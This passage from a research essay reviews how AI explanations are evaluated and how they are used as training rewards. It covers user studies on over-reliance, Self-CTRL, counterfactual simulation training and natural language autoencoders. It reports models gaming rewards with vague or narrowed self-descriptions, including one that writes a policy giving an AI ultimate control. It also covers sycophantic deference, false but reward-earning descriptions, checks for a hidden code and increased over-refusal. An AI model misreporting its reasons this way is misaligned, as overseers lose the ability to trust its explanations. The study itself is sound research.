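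Disagreement can also arise because several models fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula, trained five kinds of model on them, and used SHAP to explain each one. All five had low error, but the importance SHAP assigned to credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4, against a true value of 31.25. SHAP also ranked late payments above the share of available credit in use for some models and below it for others.

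To remedy this, Li has language models write many explanations of the data, starting from different prompts. The models make predictions from each explanation and revise it in light of the errors. Li then splits the revised explanations into separate claims and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations.

The example lender shows how this can go wrong. Three rules that only list requirements each match the lender's decisions for seven of the eight kinds of applicant.

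| Rule for approval | The one kind of applicant it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| High income | High income, high debt, not northern |
| High income and low debt | High income, high debt, northern |
| High income and northern postcode | High income, low debt, not northern |

Only high income is required by more than half of the rules, so a vote on claims produces "high income" and drops debt and postcode. The result is no more accurate than the rules it came from. A vote on decisions is right about all eight kinds of applicant, because each rule is wrong about a different kind. But the reader then has to follow three rules and a vote, which is more complicated than the lender's actual rule.

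Li also assumes that a badly wrong explanation can't lead to nearly perfect predictions. That assumption is unsafe when features are correlated, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. An explanation that relies on race could predict COMPAS scores well even if race played no part in calculating them.

Li calls an explanation "faithful" if it is true of the data, even if it is not true of any particular model. Each of SHAP's five answers could be correct about its own model. If a bank's model approves only people with high income and low debt, it will refuse someone with high income and high debt because of her debt. The consensus explanation, "high income", would leave out that reason.

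## Whether people can check an explanation

The four accounts leave out the person who receives the explanation. That person has asked a particular question and often has to decide whether to believe the answer in a few minutes, without access to the model's internals. Some philosophers have built theories of explanation around this person, and experimenters have measured what explanations do for people.

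### Explanations as answers to questions

In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. In his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, such a question asks why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives, which he called the contrast class. It also assumes a relevance relation, the kind of connection the questioner wants to hear about. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why it is warped when another one is straight, or when it used to be straight itself. They may want the cause of the warping, or the purpose the shape serves in a power station.

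Suppose the example lender refuses a woman with a high income, high debt and a postcode outside the north. It approved her colleague, who has the same income and debt but lives in the north, and her neighbour, who has the same income but low debt. If she asks why the lender treated her differently from her colleague, the answer is her postcode. If she asks about her neighbour, the answer is her debt. Both answers about the refusal are true, but a grader who doesn't know which comparison she has in mind can't tell which is better.

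The other accounts take the explanandum as given, and van Fraassen's adds a way to specify it. The Encyclopedia points out that a follower of Hempel could accept this much, because choosing what to explain is separate from judging whether something explains it. But van Fraassen also let the relevance relation vary with people's interests. In one of his stories, someone built a tower to a certain height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, and van Fraassen held that in this context the shadow explains the height. Critics reply that the builder's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height.

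Kitcher and Salmon objected that if nothing limits the relevance relation, any true statement can explain any other. For example, one could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. A defender can answer that modern science doesn't recognize astral influence. The Encyclopedia describes this answer as plausible but limited, because it relies mostly on whatever scientists currently accept and gives no guidance when they disagree about what explains what.

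A better answer for anyone who evaluates AI models is to fix the relevance relation in advance. They can decide, for example, that a fact is relevant only if changing it would have changed the decision. The person asking still chooses the comparison, but an experiment determines the answer. This test excludes the planets, as it excluded the Tuesday rule. Van Fraassen's own rules also require an answer to be true and to make the event more probable relative to the alternatives, so a satisfying but false answer would fail even without a fixed relation.

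### Understanding as successful use

The philosopher Henk de Regt looks at what people can do after receiving an explanation. In his view, a student who knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming, and can say so in an exam, does not understand global warming until they can connect cause and effect. To do that, they need some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Páez applies this view to AI and argues that researchers should stop trying to define "explanation" and aim for understanding instead. People show that they understand a system by using their knowledge of it successfully, for instance to work out what would happen if something changed, repair the system or game it.

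This view requires testing the reader as well as the text. An interventionist asks which what-if questions an explanation answers, and De Regt and Páez would ask whether this reader can now answer them. A regulator and a loan applicant might read the same page, and only one of them might then be able to answer the questions. The standard also changes with time and place. De Regt notes that seventeenth-century physicists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted by contact, but that eighteenth-century physicists, after Newton's success, accepted action at a distance.

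Páez doesn't require explanations to be strictly true, but an explanation needs to do more than satisfy people to succeed. An applicant who hears that the lender approves people with high incomes may be content with that explanation, but will wrongly predict that the woman with high debt outside the north will get a loan. De Regt also requires that the theories people reason from agree with observation and don't contradict themselves.

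A harder problem is that an explanation can be useful for one task but not for another. Carrying the one predicts Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums well, but an engineer trying to repair the model's arithmetic would look for a carried digit and not find one. Evaluators can therefore judge an explanation by its "successful use" only after they specify the use.

Researchers often don't run such tests. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included a user study. He also describes a 2021 experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues asked people to identify the factor that decided a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations improved neither ability compared with no explanation. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the deciding factor but not predict the advice.

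### Liking, trusting, predicting and catching errors

Studies with human participants measure at least four things, and a good result on one of them says little about the rest.

| What researchers measure | How they measure it | What a good score is compatible with |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of how clear or helpful the explanation is | A false explanation |
| Trust | Ratings of trust, or how often people follow the model | A model that is often wrong |
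| Predicting the model | Guesses about its output on new inputs | Not noticing when that output is wrong |
| Catching its errors | Rejecting wrong answers while accepting right ones | An explanation that is untrue of the model |

Even the row on trust combines trust with reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes the two. It defines trust as a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt, and measures reliance by how often participants use the system's predictions. Over-reliance means relying on a system when one shouldn't. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts as over-reliance both accepting wrong outputs and handing over decisions that a person ought to make.

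Older experiments, on models much simpler than chatbots, had already shown that people can do better on one of these measures without doing better on another. In a 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better but were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported the same year that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether it was right or wrong. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but they did just as well when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

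People can even catch more errors when they like a system less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", in which the software makes people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the explanation. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

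### Do language models' explanations help people catch errors?

Being able to check an explanation matters more with language models, because chatbots give fluent justifications for nearly everything they say, including their mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered hard yes/no or either/or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after reading a response from a fictional model called Theta. The response was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

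| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. People agreed more with the wrong answers to begin with because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. This choice makes the absolute figures a poor guide to everyday use but doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of response.

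People's ratings did not help distinguish good explanations from bad. On a seven-point scale for how well the response justified its answer, they rated explanations of right answers 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also made people more confident in the wrong answers and less than half as likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

People did rely less on wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A developer who trained a model to write smoother explanations could remove this clue without making any of the answers more accurate.

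In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 high-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had solved problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems themselves. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of response. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

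| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell the difference. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The reasoning text made people accept more right answers without changing how often they accepted wrong ones. The group that saw no explanation had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted (47.3%). People who saw two-sided arguments did best on wrong answers, but each group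 judged only about 100 of them. The advantage over no explanation was about seven judgements, and chance alone would often produce a gap that size. Two-sided arguments are worth testing in a larger trial.

Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments highest and the text R1 had produced on the way to its answer lowest. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could hardly be a record of how R1 reached its answer.

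Results also vary with the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, began with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In the first study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed confidence (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). Adding the explanation raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%. In a second study, with 100 people, adding a language model's explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly change accuracy.

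The third study used logic questions from the American law-school entrance test, with 80 people in four groups and an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation scored 72.5%, and those who saw a human expert's explanation scored only 55.5%. When the AI was wrong, people with ChatGPT-5's explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer, so they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. About two thirds of the overall gain from ChatGPT-5's explanation came from following the AI more often when it was right, and one third from correcting it. The paper reports an identical test statistic for overall accuracy and for error correction, probably by mistake, so the error-correction result is less certain.

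### People and models as judges of the same explanations

Those experiments test whether people can tell that an answer is wrong. Other studies test whether people can predict the model's answers, but most use language models in place of people. Hong and Roth used both people and language models in their January 2026 study of yes/no questions. They asked 28 volunteers, all university students, to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

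With an explanation, volunteers' accuracy in predicting the model's answers rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose most, by six points, when the follow-up question came with extra background facts. On three sets of questions written by language models, it did not improve on average. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because a detail in the explanation sounded relevant. One reasoned that since the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

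The model judges gained far more, about 15 and 30 points, partly because they could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to guess every time. For example, on one set of questions about GPT-4, the weaker judge's score rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it could read GPT-4's chain of thought. Much of the rise came from answering more of the questions, 91% instead of 57%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33. That is still larger than the gain for people answering the same type of question, who improved from 46% to 47%.

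The judges and the people also often made different predictions. They gave the same yes/no prediction about 60% of the time, with or without the explanation, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Mayne and colleagues used only language models to make the predictions, so their positive results show that the explanations contain usable information. It is uncertain whether people can extract that information, and a study of 28 students reading GPT-4's explanations is too small to settle this.

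### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations often fail to help because many people won't bother to check when checking is nearly as much work as doing the task themselves. People weigh the effort of checking against both the effort of doing the task and the risk of simply accepting the answer.

A little arithmetic shows how cheap a check has to be. Let *s* be the time it takes to do the task, *v* the time it takes to check the AI's answer, and *p* the share of answers that are right. Someone who checks every answer, and redoes the task only when the check fails, spends *v* + (1 − *p*)*s* on average. Doing everything from scratch takes *s*, so checking saves time only if

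*v* < *p* × *s*

If a task takes ten minutes and the AI is right 60% of the time, the check has to take less than six minutes to save time. This assumes that the check is always correct, so in practice it has to be even shorter.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In the first, some people saw only the exit the AI recommended, and others also saw the path to it highlighted. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people over-relied on the AI by accepting a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much easier than searching. People over-relied more when the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the path. Paying people more for correct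 answers also reduced over-reliance.

The AI's mistakes were unusually easy to spot in these mazes. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would notice. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, its explanation rarely contains such an obvious error.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) turns this point into a general theory that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but showing the AI's answer and confidence without any explanation had worked too. All 29 results fit the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after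 the results were known, and five successes are not many.

Their example of a check worth making is a quoted passage. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm it in a few seconds without reading the whole article. A step in a proof can also be quick to check. To show that 2,701 isn't prime, an AI can write 37 × 73 = 2,701, which takes one multiplication to check. Someone trying the primes in order would need twelve divisions to find a factor.

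Highlighting words in a film review may not make an AI's label easier to check. Fok and Weld imagine a reviewer who loves the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights are a fair indication of why the AI gave that label, but to find out that it is wrong, a reader has to read the rest of the review, which is as much work as labeling it without the AI.

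Many explanations can also show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If the AI's route runs through a wall, that route is bad, but there may be another way out. Likewise, an answer supported by an irrelevant quotation may still be right.

The difference between Cohen's visual puzzles and logic questions fits this theory. A logic question contains everything readers need, so they can compare each sentence of the explanation with the text. For a visual puzzle, they have to translate the words back into shapes, as with the written directions through the maze. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how long people took to check, so this is only a plausible reading.

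An easy check helps only if people make it. When Kim and colleagues supplied links, people opened one in only 22 to 28% of cases, and some took the presence of links as a sign of quality. Over-reliance still fell, but the sources were real and mostly accurate, and the same habit could lead people to trust a chatbot that cites sources carelessly. Designers can make people slow down by marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports earlier findings that these measures reduce over-reliance but often add time and don't reliably make people better at knowing when to rely on the model.

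### Checking the reason as well as the answer

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. If a quotation proves that Einstein was born in Ulm, it doesn't matter whether the AI used it to reach its answer. This is right for someone who wants a correct answer, but it doesn't help a woman who was refused a loan. She has no correct answer to look up, and she wants to know whether the reason she was given is why she was refused.

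How difficult such a check is depends mostly on access. If the lender let the applicant submit trial applications, she could test its claim that it refused her because of her high debt and her postcode. She would apply once with low debt and once with a northern postcode, and if the claim is true, both applications should be approved. Without trials, she couldn't check the explanation at all, however clearly the lender had written it.

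General claims take more work to check. Suppose a lender uses 20 yes/no facts and states that two of them, high income and low debt, guarantee a loan. The other 18 facts can combine in 262,144 ways. Someone could refute the claim by finding one combination that leads to a refusal, but to confirm it they would have to try every combination or have a proof.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out a legal version of the criterion in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The court held that EU data-protection law entitles her to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. Sending her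 the algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to answering Woodward's what-if questions. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. So someone independent of the company may be able to inspect the method even when the customer can't.

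### When a model does the checking

Few people will ever run 262,144 trial applications, but a language model can run many overnight. It can also edit prompts, compare thousands of answers and read long reasoning texts that no user would finish.

People lose several things when they leave the checking to a model, starting with evidence of whether explanations help them. A model judge that agrees with people only 60% of the time can't replace them in a study of this, even if its own predictions are better. A company that tested its explanations only on model judges could conclude that users understand its product when they just feel more confident about it.

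Using one model to check another's explanation may also make the check less independent. If the two models come from the same family or learned from similar text, both may accept the same bad argument. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, models that read the same reasoning often agreed on the same wrong answer.

On De Regt's and Páez's view, people who rely on a second model to check an explanation also lose the understanding. A user who hears from a second model that the first one's explanation is sound has a verdict to trust, but is no better able to predict, correct or challenge the first model, and now relies on two systems. That may be acceptable for a routine decision, as it is when people rely on a doctor's second opinion, but it is less acceptable for a regulator, whose job is to find out for itself.

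People can keep more control if the model does the searching and gives them a result that is easy to check. Suppose a checker goes through the lender's 262,144 combinations and finds one applicant with a high income and low debt whom the lender refuses. The regulator can confirm the refusal by submitting that application, without trusting the checker. If the checker reports that it found no such applicant, the regulator has to trust that it searched properly, unless the checker also supplies a proof that the regulator can verify.

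## Using the criteria as training rewards

Most of the tests so far scored explanations from models not trained to pass them. A developer can also use the score as a training reward, which makes high-scoring explanations more likely. This can make a good measure unreliable, because training also favours explanations that score well for the wrong reason.

Training can amplify a small flaw in a criterion. Suppose one explanation in a hundred is an empty phrase that gets a perfect score of 1, and the other 99 score 0.7. The average is 0.703, so the flaw hardly affects the measurement. But suppose each round of training makes every kind of explanation more common in proportion to its score. The ratio of empty phrases to other explanations then grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in every round. After 13 rounds, the empty phrase makes up about half of all explanations, and after 26 rounds,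 about 99%.

The example lender shows what the wrong reasons might be. It refuses a woman with a high income, high debt and a postcode outside the north, though its stated rule is "we approve everyone with a high income". If training rewards agreement between rule and decisions, the lender can raise its score in several ways:

- State the true rule.
- Narrow the rule to something true that leaves her case out, such as "we refuse everyone without a high income".
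- Retreat to "we lend responsibly", which fits any decision.
- Start approving everyone with a high income.

Only the true rule explains her refusal, but a reward for agreement can favour all four.

### Rewarding rules that predict behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its general account of itself agrees with what it does. The model answers two separate prompts. One asks how it handles a certain kind of request, and the answer is the explanation *e*. The other is a request of that kind, and the answer is the behaviour *b*. The model writes each answer without seeing the other. A consistency function φ(*e*, *b*) scores how well the explanation fits the behaviour, and training tries to maximize the average of φ.

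Training can do this in two directions. Explanation training compares several candidate explanations with the model's most likely response and makes the better-fitting explanations more likely. Behaviour training compares several candidate responses with the model's most likely explanation and makes the better-fitting responses more likely. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines them:

loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

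Their simplest experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads. Pres and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write sequences of flips for all of them, but told it the probabilities for only 50. They then applied explanation training to 40 of the other coins and held ten back. If the model wrote *h* heads and *t* tails for a coin and stated a probability of heads *p*, the reward was

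φ = [*h* log *p* + *t* log(1 − *p*)] ÷ (*h* + *t*)

For a sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails, the model's reward is −0.61 if it states a 0.7 probability of heads, −0.69 if it states 0.5, and −0.76 if it states 0.9. The reward is highest when the stated probability equals the share of heads, so the model can't increase its reward by being vague.

The measure of success was *R*², which is 1 if every stated probability is right and 0 if the statements are no better than giving the average for every coin. On the ten held-out coins, *R*² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. These figures are rough because they come from ten coins and one training run, but the reward seems to have taught the model to report something about its own behaviour that it couldn't report before.

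Rules about refusing requests are harder to score because no formula can determine whether a response follows a rule written in English. Pres and colleagues had the model state what it wouldn't write for a category of request, what it would write, and under what conditions. They used eight copies of the model as a jury and gave each a different moral outlook, such as utilitarianism or its rejection. They expected the jurors to disagree about a vague rule and agree about a precise one.

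They tested the results in three ways. To calculate the normalized gain, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rule. Gemini also audited each rule by writing new requests that the model should refuse if the rule was true. Finally, they used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to measure how often the model complied.

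| Training | Normalized gain | Auditor's predicted refusals that occurred | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15.0% |
| Explanations only | 0.81 | 92% | between 3.5% and 15.0% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Explanation training made the rules much more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Gemini's accuracy on the borderline requests was about 95% with the rule and 73% without it. But some of the new rules were accurate because they had become narrow. One user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to pursue. After training, the model's rule for requests about human control over AI was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems, commit suicide or hurt people. It still wrote the policy. Before training, no juror had found the model's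 rule and response consistent. After training, all eight did, although their instructions told them to reject a rule about a different topic.

Unlike the old rule, the new one doesn't lead readers to expect refusals that won't come. They can usefully infer that the model refuses only extreme requests and agrees to most others. But the rule gives no reason for writing the policy. It also makes the auditor's test easier, because an auditor who reads a rule about suicide and hacking will ask about those topics, and the model refuses such requests anyway. The 0.81 is stronger evidence than the 92%, since the borderline requests didn't depend on the rule.

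Earlier versions of the training led the model to report the same principle, "be safe", for every category. In Kitcher's terms, this is a single pattern with a very wide range and almost no stringency, and the reward had no term for stringency. Asking for specific criteria and using a jury mostly fixed this for Llama, but the method worked poorly on Qwen3-8B. Qwen complied with nearly every training request, so a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one, and its rules hardly improved Gemini's predictions. Rewarding true rules therefore requires both requests that the model complies with and requests that it refuses.

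### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

Suppose the lender changes its decisions so that everyone with a high income gets a loan. Its stated rule is now true and general and entails each new approval, as Hempel required. The rule also correctly predicts what would happen if an applicant's debt or postcode were different. But it doesn't explain why the lender refused the woman with high debt last month, because the rule was false then.

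So behaviour training can produce a true explanation of later decisions but not of earlier ones. That may be enough for a regulator, who might prefer a lender that follows a published rule to one that accurately describes an arbitrary rule.

The Self-CTRL results don't show that behaviour training achieved even this. After this training, Gemini predicted the model's responses correctly 78.5% of the time without the rule, but only about 72% of the time with it. Pres and colleagues think the untrained rules were so vague that adjusting responses to satisfy them made the model more cautious in general, instead of changing its behaviour in ways specific to the rule. A control supports this explanation: when they rewarded responses that the model would endorse without seeing any rule, the auditor's predictions were slightly more accurate than after behaviour training. Harmful responses fell from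 15.0% to 0.5%, which is an improvement in safety, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. The fall in harmful responses is weak evidence that the model was doing what it had said it would do.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts answers to changed questions

An interventionist reward pays for correct answers to what-if questions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply one to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The method has five steps, and each round of training repeats all but the first:

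1. Make pairs of questions. In one version, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question leaves it out. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for instance by turning "most" into "least".
2. Run the model on both questions and keep its reasoning on the original.
3. Give a simulator the original question, reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the changed question. The reasoning scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A second prediction without the reasoning shows whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, which affects how much the example counts.
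4. If the reasoning scored 0, have the model rewrite it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

The reward encourages the model to say that it followed the professor when the cue changed its answer, and not to say so when the cue made no difference. There is no penalty for following the professor. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b whether eating a husband's last doughnut was morally unacceptable, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model called it a minor matter, answered no and never gave the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, said it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and then answered no.

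To score the planted cues, Hase and Potts multiplied the share of influenced answers that the simulator correctly identified by the same share for uninfluenced answers, then took the square root. A simulator that always predicted "no influence" would often be right but would score zero. Training raised this score by about 35 points, with gains of 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On one set, the simulator identified 87% of the influenced answers, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Instructions alone helped much less, and even with a prompt that described the test, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below the trained version.

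On the general questions written by a language model, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, it rose just as much when the simulator did not see the reasoning, so the model's answers had become more consistent but its explanations had not become more informative. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

The method also didn't work for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Cues against an answer changed the model's answer 18% of the time, compared with 22% for cues in favour, so the model had nearly as much influence to report. Hase and Potts suspect that the cause is language models' trouble with negation.

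Training carried over to new subjects and to supporting cues the model had never seen, but not between planted cues and general questions in either direction. The model seems to have learned to look for a suggested answer and report whether it followed the suggestion. This is useful because deference to users is a common fault, but it is much narrower than the ability to explain a decision.

The way a developer applies the reward also affects training time and the length of the reasoning. A model that could rewrite its failed reasoning reached a score in two hours that took more than ten hours with reinforcement learning alone, in which the model only samples answers and learns from their scores. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed its length. Longer text is more likely to mention the deciding factor somewhere, so a reward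 for prediction can favour length even if the developer doesn't want it to.

### Learning from thousands of experiments

Karvonen and colleagues trained on a much wider range of causes, using the same kind of prompt-editing experiments in which activation-reading tools had been no help. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. They determined the correct answer by running the edited prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

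This training generalized further than the training with cues. Both models improved on behaviours they hadn't been trained on, on conversations from an automated testing tool, and on planted hints, which the training data had not targeted. They ranked true claims above false ones about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations. Their yes-or-no answers were less reliable. When a user's opinion had swayed the 397B model, it said so in only 11% of cases after training, up from zero. It still answered no to most of the claims it had learned to rank as more likely to be true.

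A model that can only answer questions about proposed edits is little use to someone who has no idea what caused the behaviour, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write free-form explanations, using the investigators' reports as examples. These explanations helped weak simulators predict the model's behaviour but made strong simulators less accurate. The trained models confidently cited specific experiments, often wrongly. Any relevant detail helped a weak simulator, but a strong one could already predict the behaviour fairly well from the conversation, and the false details led it to change correct predictions.

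When the hint was a user's opinion, the trained 8B model's explanations cited the opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where it had affected the model's answer and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. For hints planted in multiple-choice questions, the figures were 59% and 58%. The trained 397B model did better, with 68% accuracy across both kinds of hint, compared with 59% before training and 64% for Opus.

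These models learned by imitation, without a simulator rewarding them for useful explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that such a reward would fail. It does show that the choice of simulator would matter, because a developer who used a weak simulator as the judge would have rewarded the explanations that misled the strong ones. The contrast between the two kinds of training makes sense because an experiment can settle each yes-or-no question, but nothing in the second kind checked whether a newly written explanation was true.

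### Rewarding descriptions of internal states

Mechanistic training asks the model about its internal computations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use existing interpretability methods to produce the answers, then train a model to give the same answers in words. They ask three kinds of question about Llama-3.1-8B:

- What kind of text activates a certain internal feature? An automated search finds the description that best predicts when the feature is active.
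- How would the output change if an activation came from another input? The researchers might take one from "Rome is the capital of" and insert it while the model reads "Paris is the capital of".
- How would the answer change without a certain part of the prompt, such as a hint?

The second kind of question comes closest to what the mechanistic account requires, because the answer depends on what an internal part does. A judge scored the trained model's feature descriptions 76 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions, compared with 40 for the untrained model's best attempts and 59 for copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data. Training on 0.8% of the data was enough to match the copying method.

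This reward can't detect errors in the interpretability method that supplies the answers. If the automated search labels a feature "city names" when it responds only to capital cities, the model gets the full reward for repeating the mistake.

Natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a model describes an activation and a second copy rebuilds it, avoid the need for reference answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward each description for the accuracy of the reconstruction:

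*r* = −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is its reconstruction. Raw activations at first produced nonsense, so the team began by having Claude summarize passages and training both copies on the summaries. After this step, the reconstructions captured 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%.

The texts helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, and the team then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The team also found little sign that the two copies had developed a private code, because paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction.

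But the reward favors informative text, and false sentences can be informative. In tests on Opus 4.6, the texts contained false claims about the passage at a substantial rate. That rate stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for judging individual claims.

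*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested the weakness on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote the initial descriptions normally in one version of the training and was instructed to make every statement false in another.

| Initial descriptions | Variation captured after training | Claims true of the passage after training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

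The two versions earned almost the same reward, though one made true claims about eleven times as often. Even with the normal start, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as the reward rose. One possible reason for the similar rewards is that both versions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and reconstruction depends heavily on that word. Another is that the falsehoods varied systematically with the passage, so the second copy could learn to decode them.

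Reinforcement learning did remove useless text. When the experimenters ended every initial description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, because it took up space and was the same for every activation. The reward therefore removes empty statements but not misleading ones. This experiment used one small model with little training data. The texts for Opus 4.6 are much better, with 64% of their claims about general themes true, but only 24% of their claims about specific details. The Opus 4.6 system also captured less of the variation (61%) than the small one did, so a higher reconstruction score does not guarantee a truer text.

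### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

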